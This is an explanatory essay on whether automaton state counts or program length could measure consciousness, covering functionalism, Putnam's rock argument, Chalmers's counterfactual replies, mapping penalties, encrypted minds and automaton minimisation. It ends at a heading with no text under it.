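# Automaton size and program length as measures of consciousness

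## What it would mean to measure consciousness by size

Some philosophers and neuroscientists have proposed measuring consciousness by the size of the computation a system performs. They would identify the computation, measure its size, and infer from that size the system's capacity for experience, meaning the range or amount of conscious experience the system could have, whatever it is experiencing now. A thermostat, a bee, a person and a data centre all process information. If experience depends on that processing, perhaps one number computed from it could rank all four.

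The neuroscientist Christof Koch opened *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness* (Scientific American, 2009) with the examples of a robotic vacuum cleaner, a bee and a newborn baby. Almost everyone thinks the baby is conscious, almost nobody thinks the vacuum cleaner is, and opinions about the bee vary. Koch complained that tradition, religion and law shape these opinions, and that people have no step-by-step procedure for reaching them.

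Kanai and Fujisawa (2024) argue in *Toward a universal theory of consciousness* that a theory of consciousness should let us determine whether any fully described dynamical system is conscious, including a brain, a hurricane or a computer. A full description specifies how the system passes from one condition to the next, for instance through a matrix of transition probabilities. The answer must also depend on a property of the system itself, not on an outside observer's judgement. Kanai and Fujisawa think most current theories fall short because nobody has defined terms like "global workspace" (a hub that shares information across the brain) precisely enough to look for one in a hurricane. Size measures avoid this problem, at least in principle, because anything with a transition matrix has a size. But someone would still have to say at what size consciousness begins, or argue that even the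 smallest systems have some degree of it.

### Functionalism and the machine table

Functionalism gives the reason to look for consciousness in a computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that a state counts as a thought or a pain because of the role it plays in a system, whatever the system is made of. In a deliberately simple version, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce worry, wincing, and a wish to be rid of it. On this account, an android is also in pain if it has a silicon state that plays that role.

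Hilary Putnam (1975) gave the view its early "machine-state" form in *The nature of mental states*. He suggested that an organism able to feel pain is a probabilistic automaton, and that a machine table captures its organisation. For every combination of a state and a complete set of sensory inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each motor output. In the simpler case without probabilities, it gives one next state and one output for each combination. A table has a definite number of entries, so if a table specifies a mind, counting the entries seems a natural way to measure how much mind there is.

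Putnam's hypothesis depended on the kind of machine table an organism has, not on how many states it has. The organism needed something like a set of preferences, an ability to learn from experience, and sensors for damage. He also ruled out any candidate whose parts each had an organisation of that kind, so a swarm of bees would not qualify as a single subject of pain, although it has vastly more states than a bee. A size measure therefore needs an added premise, that more organisation brings more experience, which a functionalist can reject.

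Most later functionalists gave up the table because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, its states are total states of the system. A person who is in pain and wants coffee is in one state, and the same person in pain without wanting coffee is in another, so no single entry is "pain". Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, adds that nobody could simply list beliefs as separate states, because there may be no upper limit to the things a person could believe, and because a list would miss the connection between believing that John loves Mary and believing that Mary loves John. This does less harm to a size measure than to a theory of what pain is, because a size measure needs the table to capture the whole organisation but doesn't need a row for pain. However, the measure would then count total states, which multiply quickly, since twenty independent yes-or-no features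 already give 1,048,576 of them.

An old worry about functionalism also applies to every measure in this family. Block imagines a vast army of people who together carry out the functional organisation of a human mind and act as the brain of a robot body. The army and the human brain would have the same table, so any measure computed from the table alone would give them the same value. A reader who is sure that the army feels nothing has reason to reject all these measures.

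### States, automata and programs

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine that has a finite number of states, moves between them according to its inputs, and produces outputs. For example, a thermostat might switch the heater on only after two cold readings in a row, so that brief draughts don't trigger it, and switch it off after any warm reading.

| State | Heater | Next state after a cold reading | Next state after a warm reading |
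|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | off | Primed | Idle |
| Primed | off | Heating | Idle |
| Heating | on | Heating | Idle |

The heater is off in both Idle and Primed, but they are different states because a cold reading turns the heater on from Primed and leaves it off from Idle. A state in this sense summarizes what the system would do next under each possible input. In *Canonical Functionalism*, Kanai and Ma (2026) write such a machine as a quadruple (*X*, *x*₀, *δ*, *o*), where *X* is the set of states, *x*₀ is the starting state, *δ* maps a state and an input to the next state, and *o* maps a state to its output. In the thermostat, *X* has three members, *x*₀ is Idle, *δ*(Idle, cold) = Primed and *o*(Idle) = off.

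This machine has 3 states. It is often easier to express the count in bits by taking its base-2 logarithm. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers gives the standard rule that one state out of *n* carries log₂ *n* bits, so the thermostat's count is about 1.58 bits, and the twenty yes-or-no features above carry 20 bits.

Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can run any program). A very short program can produce a million zeros, but a typical record of a million coin tosses requires a program about as long as the record itself.

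### Three things people call complexity

State count and program length both measure the size of a description. People who claim that consciousness requires complexity may instead mean the time and memory that a computation uses as it runs, or the richness of a system's activity, which is how varied and hard to predict its patterns are. A system with a short description can score very high on either of these measures. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation fits on a few pages, but no computer could finish the search. A short program can also print the digits of π, which look random.

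Brains are another example. In *An information integration theory of consciousness*, Tononi (2004) points out that cortical neurons fire at similar average rates in deep sleep and in quiet wakefulness. In deep sleep, though, nearly all of them alternate together between firing and silence about once a second. The wiring and the size of its description are the same as they were an hour earlier, but the activity is much more monotonous.

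David Chalmers doubts that any of these matters in itself. In his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* he argues that complexity matters only through the role it plays. Life needs complexity because adaptation and reproduction need it. If consciousness needs complexity, it is because complexity makes some further functional property possible, and he finds that property hard to identify. This seems right, and it means that anyone defending a size measure has to say what the property is.

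### The photodiode, the brain and the camera

In a 2004 paper, Tononi suggests one possible measure, the number of alternatives that a system rules out. He imagines a person facing a blank screen that turns on and off, who says "light" or "dark" each time it changes. Beside the person is a photodiode, a simple light sensor, that beeps when the screen is lit. Both distinguish light from dark correctly. The photodiode has two possible states, so it generates 1 bit of information when it enters one of them. The person who sees the screen light up enters one of an enormous number of possible states. The screen could instead have shown a frame from any film anyone could ever make, and each frame would have looked different to the person, so seeing plain light rules out all of those too. On this account, seeing a blank screen is as informative as seeing a crowded street, because the information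 depends on the number of alternatives ruled out and not on the detail in the scene.

That is the best intuition in favor of the size measures, but Tononi himself showed that it cannot be enough. The sensor of a one-megapixel camera is a million photodiodes side by side. It has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with 301,030 digits, and it too would enter a different state for every frame of every film, yet nobody thinks the camera is conscious. Tononi attributes this to the fact that the photodiodes do not affect one another. Cutting the sensor into a million pieces would leave its performance unchanged, whereas cutting the connections in a brain is disastrous. He therefore proposed measuring integration as well as the repertoire of states, with a quantity he named Φ.

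Koch makes the same point with the 60-gigabyte disk in his laptop, which holds 480 billion bits. He puts the human cortex at 20 billion neurons, which amounts to 20 billion bits if each neuron is treated as simply on or off. Measured in bits, the disk's raw repertoire is therefore roughly 24 times that of the cortex, and the repertoire of the data centre from the opening is far larger still.

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?* that it is a fallacy to put a thermostat and a brain on one scale at all. He says that experience requires change through time, and that time is effectively frozen for a thing that is merely in the state "hot" or "cold". This is an objection to measuring consciousness by the size of a repertoire, which is only a list of states. It has less force against counting the states of an automaton, because a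 machine table also includes how each state leads to the next, though Brette could fairly answer that a table is not itself a process either.

### Capacity, level and moral weight

Even if a number measured something sound, we would still need to specify what it measured. Tononi treats consciousness as a potential. A person who woke from a coma for one second would be conscious for that second without running through any repertoire of states, and on his theory a brain whose neurons were all silent but ready to respond would also be conscious. He also uses Φ to explain why consciousness fades in deep sleep. He can do this because Φ changes with the neurons' readiness to respond, which varies from hour to hour.

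The automaton table for a whole person includes both sleeping and waking states, so the state count is the same whether the person is asleep or awake. The count might measure capacity for experience, but it cannot measure the level of consciousness, which is how conscious a system is at a given time, for example when awake or anaesthetised.

Moral weight, meaning how much a being's interests should matter in a decision, is a further question, and deriving it from any count requires an ethical premise. A creature with few possible experiences might suffer terribly in one of them, which is a reason for caution about proposals to base animals' moral weight on their number of neurons.

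### Five tests for a measure

The five tests below are for judging whether to trust a measure of consciousness. They are compiled here from demands in the literature, and no single author states them all.

A measure of consciousness by size must not depend on the names an observer gives to a system's states. If an engineer renames the thermostat's three states A, B and C, the count should still be three. Kanai and Ma note that an observer can call a voltage "1" or a neural activation "red", and that such labels, though useful, are not part of the system. John Searle made a stronger objection to Tononi's theory, which Barthelmeß, Furbach and Schon (2020) recount in *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning*. He argued that information in the ordinary engineering sense depends on an observer, while consciousness does not. Koch and Tononi replied that they measure differences that make a difference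 to the system itself. For state counts, regrouping is a harder problem than renaming, because an observer who sorts the same physical conditions into different states gets a different automaton, and Putnam accepted that one system can realise many automata at once.

The number should also not change with irrelevant details of implementation. Chalmers gives the example of a scratch on the back of a compact disc, which doesn't affect the player and so doesn't change the information on the disc. Kanai and Ma describe a lift controller that might run on relays or on software, and that might store the same condition in either of two memory registers. If the choice of register would make no difference to how the controller responds to any future input, they want the two to count as one state, which means reducing the automaton before counting. However, people disagree about which details are irrelevant.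 For Kanai and Ma, two systems with the same reduced automaton cannot differ in any functional property that matters to consciousness. Tononi counts the internal wiring as relevant. He holds that if someone stimulated every neuron in a brain to fire exactly as yours do, while blocking the synapses between them, that brain would be unconscious. Anyone who applies this test therefore has to decide whether internal wiring matters.

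A measure must also separate systems that plainly differ in consciousness, such as a person and a photodiode, or a person and a camera. Raw repertoire fails this test because it ranks a laptop disk above a human cortex. Few cases are this plain, and a measure would be most useful for unclear ones, such as bees.

The measure must also be possible to estimate. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 nerve cells, and Koch judged in 2009 that computing Φ for it was out of reach even with all of Google's more than 100,000 computers. Counting states by brute force is no easier, because treating each cell as on or off gives about 8 × 10^90 combinations, too many to list. Kanai and Ma concede that their construction is an idealisation and that any application would need an approximate version, perhaps one that covers only a limited span of future time. An approximation is acceptable if it ranks systems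 in the same order as the exact measure, but this has to be shown for each measure.

Finally, the number must agree with the human cases we know. Kanai and Fujisawa would first test a theory on humans and certain animals, which hardly anyone disputes are conscious, and only then extend it to machines or extraterrestrials, much as astronomers infer what exoplanets are like from physics they have checked nearby. Tononi lists several facts that a measure would have to fit. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, but damaging or even removing it barely affects consciousness. People woken from the deepest sleep often report nothing, while people woken from dreams may report vivid experience, although they were paralysed and largely cut off from their senses. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can only move their eyes upwards, so a measure that inferred variety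 of experience from variety of movement would wrongly score them about as low as a thermostat.

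## Deciding which automaton a physical system runs

The last section specified the thermostat's three states in advance. The atoms in a real thermostat never take up quite the same arrangement twice, so it has no state count until somebody decides which arrangements count as Idle, Primed and Heating. The engineer who designed the thermostat can decide this, but nobody designed a bee, and a measure of consciousness should not depend on a designer's word. In 1988 Putnam, whose machine tables had started this line of thought, argued that we are free to group physical conditions into states however we like, and that every ordinary object therefore runs every finite-state automaton.

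### Putnam's rock

*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the proof from an appendix to Putnam's book *Representation and Reality*. An object's maximal state is its complete physical condition at an instant. The proof's main premise is that an ordinary object is never in the same maximal state twice, because radiation and gravity from its changing surroundings keep altering it slightly.

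Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton with no inputs and two states, A and B. The automaton always moves from A to B and from B to A, so over seven steps it runs ABABABA.

1. Cut the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all maximal states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s2 the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7.
2. The rock never repeats a maximal state, so no maximal state belongs to two of these sets. At each moment the rock is in exactly one of them.
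3. Say that the rock is in condition *a* whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in condition *b* whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
4. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, which is the automaton's run.
5. Nothing so far depended on this particular table. For any other automaton without inputs, write down the states it would pass through and group the intervals to match.

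Chalmers points out that the meanings of *a* and *b* don't change from minute to minute. Condition *a* is one fixed set of physical conditions, and the time of day only helped to pick them out.

For anyone who wants to count states, the trouble is that other groupings are just as available.

| Interval | One state | Two states | Three states | Seven states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | A | A | A | A |
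| s2 | A | B | B | B |
| s3 | A | A | C | C |
| s4 | A | B | A | D |
| s5 | A | A | B | E |
| s6 | A | B | C | F |
| s7 | A | A | A | G |

Groupings with four, five or six states work the same way, so the rock can have any number of states from 1 to 7, which is 0 to about 2.81 bits. Dividing the same period into seconds raises the maximum to 420 states. Dividing it into slices of about 0.4 milliseconds gives the rock as many states as twenty yes-or-no features give a person.

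Putnam concluded that computation cannot be the foundation of a theory of mind, because a rock would then have whatever mind comes with running the right automaton. John Searle reached a similar view by a looser argument, in which the wall behind him runs the WordStar word processor. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, extend the conclusion to clouds, rivers and the economy. They treat it as a refutation, because in their view a theory that cannot distinguish a conscious system from a rock explains nothing. Functionalism faces a problem only if the rock runs the automaton of a mind, whereas a size measure already faces one if automata of different sizes describe the rock equally well.

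### What the rock would have done

Chalmers replies that Putnam's standard for implementation is too weak. To implement a table in which state A leads to state B, a system must be such that it would go to B if it were in A, however it came to be in A. It isn't enough that B happened to follow A. Chalmers calls this requirement a strong conditional and compares it to a law of nature. Nobody would call it a law of gravity if some freak of the surroundings made two masses attract each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today.

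The rock fails this requirement even for the transitions it went through. If a cloud had crossed the sun at 12:03, the rock would have entered a maximal state that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. Putnam argued that condition *a* determines condition *b*, but he assumed the state of the surroundings during the following minute, and given that information, almost any condition determines what comes next.

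The rock also fails to implement transitions it never went through. Suppose the table also has C leading to D and D leading to C. A run that starts in A never visits C, so Putnam's construction assigns no physical condition to C and leaves undefined what the rock would do there. Putnam has matched the rock to a trace, the list of states from one run, but the automaton is the whole table.

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's result himself with two modest additions, a clock and a dial. A clock is a part that reliably passes through a sequence of different conditions whatever happens around it. A dial is a part that can be put in many positions and stays where it is put. Chalmers suspects that most physical systems contain both, since radioactive decay may supply a clock and a mark on a rock can serve as a dial.

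In the condition [*i*, *j*], the clock is at tick *i* and the dial is at position *j*. With the dial at 1, the system goes reliably from [1, 1] to [2, 1] to [3, 1], and these conditions are matched to A, B, A and so on. C and D have not come up yet, so [1, 2], [2, 2], [3, 2] are matched to C, D, C. If the table had further unvisited states, they would be matched to conditions with the dial at 3. Every strong conditional now holds. If someone had turned the dial to 2, the system would have been in C or D and would have moved to the correct next state. The clock must never run out of ticks, but Chalmers thinks a continuous physical system can easily meet this requirement. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and has every state count.

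Chalmers attributes the problem to the automata's lack of inputs. Without inputs, a state table is only a few unbranching paths that end in loops, and a mind isn't like that. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person's life, but the person would have done something else if the world had gone differently. Chalmers says that even people who are blind, deaf and paralysed have inputs, provided we count stimulation of the optic nerve or the visual cortex instead of light at the eye. This is reasonable, but it moves the interface between the system and its surroundings, and the number of states depends on where that interface is.

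### Inputs, recorders and separate parts

Adding inputs helps only to a limited extent. Chalmers considers a system with an input memory, such as a recorder, that enters a different condition for every possible history of inputs. We can start the automaton in some state, feed it the same inputs, and match the recorder's condition to the state the automaton reaches. We again use a dial for states that never come up. Every strong conditional then holds, so a system with a recorder and a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as the system.

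Chalmers's example is a machine that answers 0 to every number. Another machine works out whether each number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. The two behave identically, so the first implements the second once it is fitted with a recorder and a dial. Chalmers finds this result very counterintuitive and sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind. Functionalism would become nearly the same as behaviourism, since two people who behave alike would have the same mind as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. The result also means that keeping a log increases a thermostat's state count. After ten readings the log has 1,024 possible contents, which can be grouped in any way.

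He therefore turns to combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of component values. Suppose there are two switches. At each step, the left switch copies the right one's previous position, and the right switch flips if the left one was up. With 1 for up and 0 for down, the pair goes from 01 to 11 to 10 and back to 01, while 00 stays the same. As an ordinary automaton, this has just four states, and a clock with a dial can easily imitate it. The combinatorial-state version requires two separate physical parts, each with two positions. If someone flips only the left one partway through, the pair must carry on correctly from the new combination. A clock with a dial doesn't meet these requirements because none of its parts copy or flip in this way.

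If the switches didn't have to be separate parts of the system, "left switch up" could mean any collection of conditions of the whole system, and anything that implemented the four-state automaton would also implement the switches. Chalmers therefore assigns each component its own region of space. He admits that this may be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory can store the same item in different places at different times.

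Someone could still get round the new rule by making every part of a system record the previous state of every other part. With three parts, each record triples in length at every step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times its original length. No physical system could keep this up for long. Chalmers is still uneasy that such a system would count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open.

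Only a mild form of the triviality remains. Everything implements an automaton with one state, most things implement one with two, and a brain implements a great many, depending on the part and the level of detail. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* emphasizes that one system can implement several automata at once, and asks whether any account of implementation can avoid this. Chalmers accepts it and says that a mind belongs to a system together with one of its automata, so one computer running two programs might have two minds. On his account, whether a given system runs a given automaton is an objective matter. That answers Putnam, but it doesn't determine which automaton's size to measure. Someone who wants to measure a bee would first have to choose among the automata it runs. The smallest always has one state, and the largest may be a description of the bee's atoms.

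The appeal to counterfactuals also has opponents. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a finite period every open system goes through the trace of an automaton's run, and he thinks this is enough to raise the problem. He argues that if a robot never uses some section of its table on a given input, deleting that section should not change what the robot feels. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise the worry by calling computation "counterfactually loaded" in a way that consciousness is not. Tim Maudlin designed a machine to illustrate the worry, which is covered in the later discussion of unused machinery. But a measure based on counting states can hardly drop the counterfactual requirement, because if only the states visited on the actual run count, a rock can again have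 as many as anyone likes.

### Charging for the mapping

The odd-and-even grouping looks like cheating because whoever made it already knew the answer. One family of proposals formalizes this suspicion by giving a mapping from physics to computation less weight the more complicated it is.

A well-known argument from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, concerns the claim that a waterfall plays chess because some mapping takes the motions of its water to the moves of a good game. Getting a move from the waterfall would require a program that translates a chess position into a state of the water, and the water's later state back into a move. The test is whether this program is faster than the best chess program that doesn't use the waterfall. If it isn't, the waterfall contributed nothing and the translating program found the move itself. A chess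 computer with unusual notation passes the test, because translating its notation is easy and finding the move is hard.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that waterfalls play chess, but it is less clear as a test for experience. It depends on whether the system would help an outside user, and a person alone on a desert island isn't helping anyone. It also depends on what the waterfall would have done with other chess positions, so it won't persuade someone who rejects the use of counterfactuals. And complexity theory usually compares how running times grow as problems get larger, so its most precise results don't apply directly to one brain of fixed size.

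Brian Tomasik, on his site Reducing Suffering, proposes charging by length instead. He would consider every interpretation of a physical system at once and weight them. If *K* is the number of bits in the shortest program that turns a full physical description of the system into a description of the computation, then the interpretation gets a weight proportional to 2^−*K*. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a mapping ten bits longer than another counts 1,024 times less. Tomasik uses the weights to average the moral value of the computations, but the same method would give an average state count:

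average size = Σ (weight of interpretation × size of the automaton under it)

where the weights add up to 1.

Tomasik acknowledges that the simplest mappings are those onto tiny automata and very short runs. Any process in the universe robustly implements an automaton that merely goes from one state to another, if everything before noon counts as the first state and everything after noon as the second. The average would therefore shift towards the smallest sizes. He also considers a version modelled on scientific inference, which rewards an interpretation for predicting the physical details as well as for being short. Given enough data, this version may favour the laws of physics, and the automaton would then be the system in full microscopic detail. Neither weighting picks out the level where anyone thinks a bee's mind is, because the first pushes towards two states and the second towards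 all the bee's particles.

Penalizing mappings by their length has a further weakness. A mapping never needs to be much longer than a program that computes the run by itself and uses the rock only to keep time. If an enormous automaton has a short program, a short mapping is therefore enough to count a rock as running it. The waterfall argument suggests judging a mapping instead by how much shorter it is than a program for the whole computation. If the two are nearly the same length, the rock has contributed almost nothing, even if both are short. *K* also depends on the language in which the programs are written, a problem that comes up again with program length itself.

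These problems would worry Tomasik less than they should worry someone who believes in size measures. He thinks people attribute consciousness to physical systems, much as they call some lumps of matter tables, and that no further fact determines whether a system is conscious. His weights can therefore depend partly on taste. Someone who holds that the bee's capacity for experience is a fact about the bee cannot accept weights that depend on taste.

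### Natural states and parts that hold together

Another proposal forbids strange groupings of states. No physicist would treat "s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" as a single state of a rock, so perhaps it should not count as one. Chalmers doubts that this can be made precise. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural groupings has to be objective too, and he sees no suitable line. *A Perspective on Putnam’s Realizability Theorem in the Context of Unconventional Computation* (2015) looks for an algorithm that would find the automaton a given physical system "naturally" implements. However, it emphasizes the practical use of a system for computing, which suits engineers with a use in mind but is harder to apply to a bee's nervous system, which has no such user.

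The philosopher Derek Shiller has proposed a more demanding constraint, which he calls integrity. Roughly, the things that play the roles in a functional organisation should correspond straightforwardly to material parts of the system, play those roles through their own causal powers, and persist over time. The rock's odd-and-even conditions would clearly fail to meet this constraint. Leonard Dung and Luke Kersten object that such constraints conflate intuitions about what it takes to compute with intuitions about what it takes to be conscious.

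Integrity seems more plausible as a condition on consciousness than on computation. A program scattered over a computer's memory and moved about as space becomes free still performs the same computation. If so, integrity does not determine the state count. The scattered program still has a large number of states, and the theory needs a separate claim that this number has no bearing on experience. A strict enough requirement on the parts would also be a problem for functionalists, because it would bring back the dependence on material that they wanted to avoid.

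### Labels, partitions and grain

Alexander Lerchner's 2026 argument targets all of these repairs. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) reports his example of a voltage sequence that can be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as the same music backwards and upside down, or as stock prices, with nothing in the voltages favouring any of the readings. For Lerchner, symbols exist only once some agent, which he calls a mapmaker, has divided continuous physical change into a finite alphabet. He concludes that computation presupposes consciousness and cannot produce it, because only an experiencing agent can make such a map.

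Bishop and Nasuto give a smaller example, from earlier work by Spencer and colleagues. A logic gate outputs 5 volts only when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", and OR if 0 volts means "true". They conclude that the function the gate computes depends on the observer.

These examples are a weaker objection to a size measure than to a theory of meaning. The gate has the same number of states whether it computes AND or OR. Putnam changed the rock's count by regrouping its conditions, not by renaming them.

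Ma and Kanai build their reply on this kind of difference. They separate three choices that go into describing a system:

- Labels are names for states, such as "true" or "Beethoven". These are arbitrary, and Ma and Kanai concede Lerchner's point about them completely.
- A partition, in their sense, fixes the boundary of the system, the variables that describe it, and the interventions that count. A theorist makes this choice, but it can turn out to be mistaken.
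- Grain is the level of detail at which to specify the states once the partition is in place. Ma and Kanai hold that the system's own dynamics can settle it.

Unlike a label, a partition can be wrong about a system, because it predicts what will happen when somebody intervenes. If the rock is forced into one of the conditions in *a*, in different surroundings, it will very likely not go on to *b*. Lerchner's side could answer that choosing the allowed interventions is itself a choice of alphabet. Ma and Kanai respond that an experiment can show this choice to be wrong, and they seem right on this point. A clock with a dial is harder to exclude, since its strange groupings predict correctly under every intervention on the state as a whole. Ma and Kanai can still reject it by another of their criteria, which requires the variables of a system to constrain one another, because the clock's ticking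 and the dial's position do not affect each other.

Effective information, one of the measures they mention, illustrates how dynamics might select a grain. It measures how much the next condition reveals about which condition someone has just set. Suppose a system has four conditions. Each of the first three leads with equal probability to any of those three, and the fourth always leads to itself. If an experimenter sets all four equally often, the next condition carries about 0.81 bits about the setting. If the experimenter instead treats the first three as a single condition and sets the two resulting conditions equally often, each leads only to itself, and the next condition carries a full bit. The coarser description is more informative, so by this criterion the system has two states rather than four, and no one has to say what the states mean to reach that result.

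But using effective information is itself a choice. Ma and Kanai acknowledge that other criteria can select other grains in the same system, and that the choice among them depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They also don't claim that any principle inside the system fixes the partition. For the worm *C. elegans*, treating each nerve cell as on or off gives at most 302 bits, while distinguishing ten levels of activity in each gives about 1,003. Experiments might support both descriptions for different purposes. The interface is just as hard to define. Tomasik asks whether the antineutrinos that leave a brain when carbon-14 decays in its neurons count among the brain's outputs. Ma and Kanai offer a measure of a system's size that is conditional on a stated boundary, interface, set of interventions and criterion for grain. Their canonical functionalism, which groups states by future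 behaviour, provides one such criterion for grain.

Bishop and Nasuto, replying to Kanai's version of this view, say that it still needs a mapmaker. They argue that "the right causal organisation" is an abstract type that many different systems could share, so someone has to decide which systems belong to it. This argument proves too much, because it would also apply to "living organism", a type on which Bishop and Nasuto rest their own theory.

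Bishop and Nasuto's metabolic objection is more serious. Two systems might have the same causal organisation while only one is alive, making and repairing its own parts. On their view, consciousness depends on having something at stake, and only the living system does. They cite a robot steered by a culture of living rat neurons, which showed no sign of agency of its own. This is weak evidence, since a small culture on a plate of electrodes might lack agency for many reasons, including its size. Still, if the objection holds, fixing the partition and the grain would give a well-defined count that did not measure consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto also treat the self-producing organisation of living things as all or nothing, so a larger automaton would not bring a machine any closer to it.

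### A mind under encryption

All the proposals so far assume that one could find a good mapping. In October 2025 Jessica Taylor raised a case in which one could not. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. In a toy version, the secret key is 37, and one encrypts a number by adding the key and keeping the last two digits. Then 5 becomes 42 and 8 becomes 45. A computer without the key adds these to get 87, and whoever holds the key subtracts 37 twice to get 13. This cipher is easy to break, but real schemes support calculations of any kind, and as far as anyone knows, no feasible amount of computing would recover the data without the key.

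Suppose a program would be conscious if it ran in the ordinary way, as functionalists allow, but it instead runs under a scheme that computes on encrypted data, and the key is destroyed. The computer still performs the calculation and would have responded correctly to different encrypted inputs, so it meets the demand for counterfactuals. The right mapping also exists, because decrypting the memory with the key would give the program's states, but the memory looks like noise to an investigator without the key.

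A mapping might be called complex because it is long, slow to use, or hard to find, and the mapping in this case is only hard to find. It is short, since it consists of a key and a standard decryption program, and it is fairly quick to use. If the difficulty of finding it counts against the mapping, then destroying a key on another continent could end someone's experience without touching the computer that runs it. Capacity for experience would then depend on what other people know, which a measure meant to be independent of the observer cannot allow. If the difficulty doesn't count, the encrypted mind has its full size, but nobody could ever estimate it. An investigator might even get a much larger number, because such schemes encrypt the same underlying state in many different forms.

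One possible response is to compare the encrypted mind to a rainbow. A rainbow appears to someone standing in the right place, but it is not located anywhere among the raindrops, and there is no further question of whether it is really there when no one is looking. Perhaps the mind is likewise there for anyone who holds the key, with no further fact about whether it exists. This fits Tomasik's view of consciousness well. It is much harder to accept for anyone who thinks that a mind exists for itself, because a rainbow has no point of view from which being observed could matter.

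A penalty for complex mappings can handle the encrypted mind if it ignores how hard a mapping is to find, but the result depends heavily on the penalty's exact form. Under Tomasik's weights, a key of 1,000 bits makes the encrypted mind count about 10^301 times less than the same mind unencrypted. Living brains would face the same sort of penalty, since any mapping from a brain's physics to an automaton would probably take far more than 1,000 bits to specify. A penalty based on how much of the computation the physical system contributes gives a more sensible result. The encrypted mind keeps its size because the computer performs nearly all of the computation and the key adds very little, while the rock keeps none because its mapping supplies all of the computation.

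## Reducing the automaton to its smallest form and counting states

Even if everyone agrees on a bee's inputs, its outputs and the physical conditions that count as its states, the count could still include redundant states. An engineer can duplicate any state in a machine table, redirect some of the transitions to the copy, and get a larger automaton that behaves exactly as before. The lift controller that can store the same condition in either of two memory registers already has such duplicates.

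Minimisation removes the padding by merging states that behave alike and discarding states the system can never enter. For deterministic automata the result is unique apart from the names of the states, so two people who start from differently padded tables for the same behaviour get the same smallest automaton. This removes the arbitrariness once the interface is fixed.

### When two states are the same

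Two states are equivalent when no future input history can tell them apart. An input history is any finite sequence of inputs, including the empty one. If *b*(*x*, *w*) is the output a system gives after starting in state *x* and receiving the history *w*, then *x* and *y* are equivalent when

*b*(*x*, *w*) = *b*(*y*, *w*) for every input history *w*.

The thermostat's Idle and Primed states behave the same on the empty history but differently after a single cold reading, which is enough to keep them separate. Two states can be merged only if they behave the same on every possible history, and there are infinitely many.

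The Myhill–Nerode theorem applies the same idea to a system's past inputs, which makes it possible to find the count without looking inside. *Banach Spaces Generated by Finite-Valued Functions* (2026) states it for devices that answer yes or no to a string of symbols. Two strings *u* and *v* are equivalent if, whatever string *w* comes next, the device gives the same answer to *uw* as to *vw*. If the strings fall into finitely many classes, the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest complete deterministic automaton that gives those answers. ("Complete" means that the table has an entry for every state and every input.)

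For the thermostat, "heater on" counts as the answer yes. The only part of its past that affects its responses is whether it has received zero, one, or at least two cold readings since the last warm one. These cases form three classes, so the thermostat needs three states. An automaton with fewer states would have to enter the same state after histories from two different classes, and it would then respond identically to some continuation that requires different responses.

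Some behaviours have infinitely many classes. A device that lights a lamp whenever it has received more cold readings than warm ones would need a different state for each possible surplus, so no finite automaton can do this.

### Reducing a machine by hand

Partition refinement finds the equivalent states in a table by starting with large groups and splitting them only when necessary. Kanai and Ma give a suitable example, a small machine that reads 0s and 1s and outputs whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s.

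| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | c | even |
| b | a | d | even |
| c | d | a | odd |
| d | c | b | odd |

1. Put states with the same output together. This gives the groups {a, b} and {c, d}.
2. Check whether each input sends all the members of a group to the same group. After a 0, a goes to b and b goes to a, so both stay in {a, b}. After a 1, a goes to c and b goes to d, so both move to {c, d}.
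3. Do the same for {c, d}. After a 0, both members stay in {c, d}, and after a 1, both move to {a, b}.
4. No group needs splitting, so the procedure stops. The reduced machine has two states, Even and Odd. A 0 leaves it where it is and a 1 moves it to the other state.

The number of states has fallen from four to two, or from 2 bits to 1. In the thermostat, the procedure does split a group. Idle and Primed start in the same group because the heater is off in both, but a cold reading sends Idle to a state with the heater off and Primed to one with the heater on. The procedure therefore separates them, and the thermostat keeps all three states.

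Before it was reduced, the parity machine's state recorded whether it had received an even or odd number of 0s. If the machine starts in a, it is in a or c when that number is even and in b or d when it is odd. Reduction removed this distinction because none of the machine's outputs depended on it.

Redundancy of this sort is very common. Automata with four nodes and two arrow labels can be wired in 390,625 ways on a simple count, but Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* reports only 1,388 distinct minimal ones. Partition refinement is fast relative to the size of the table, since every round either splits a group or ends the procedure. But the table would have too many rows to list even for the worm *C. elegans*.

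### The theorem behind canonical functionalism

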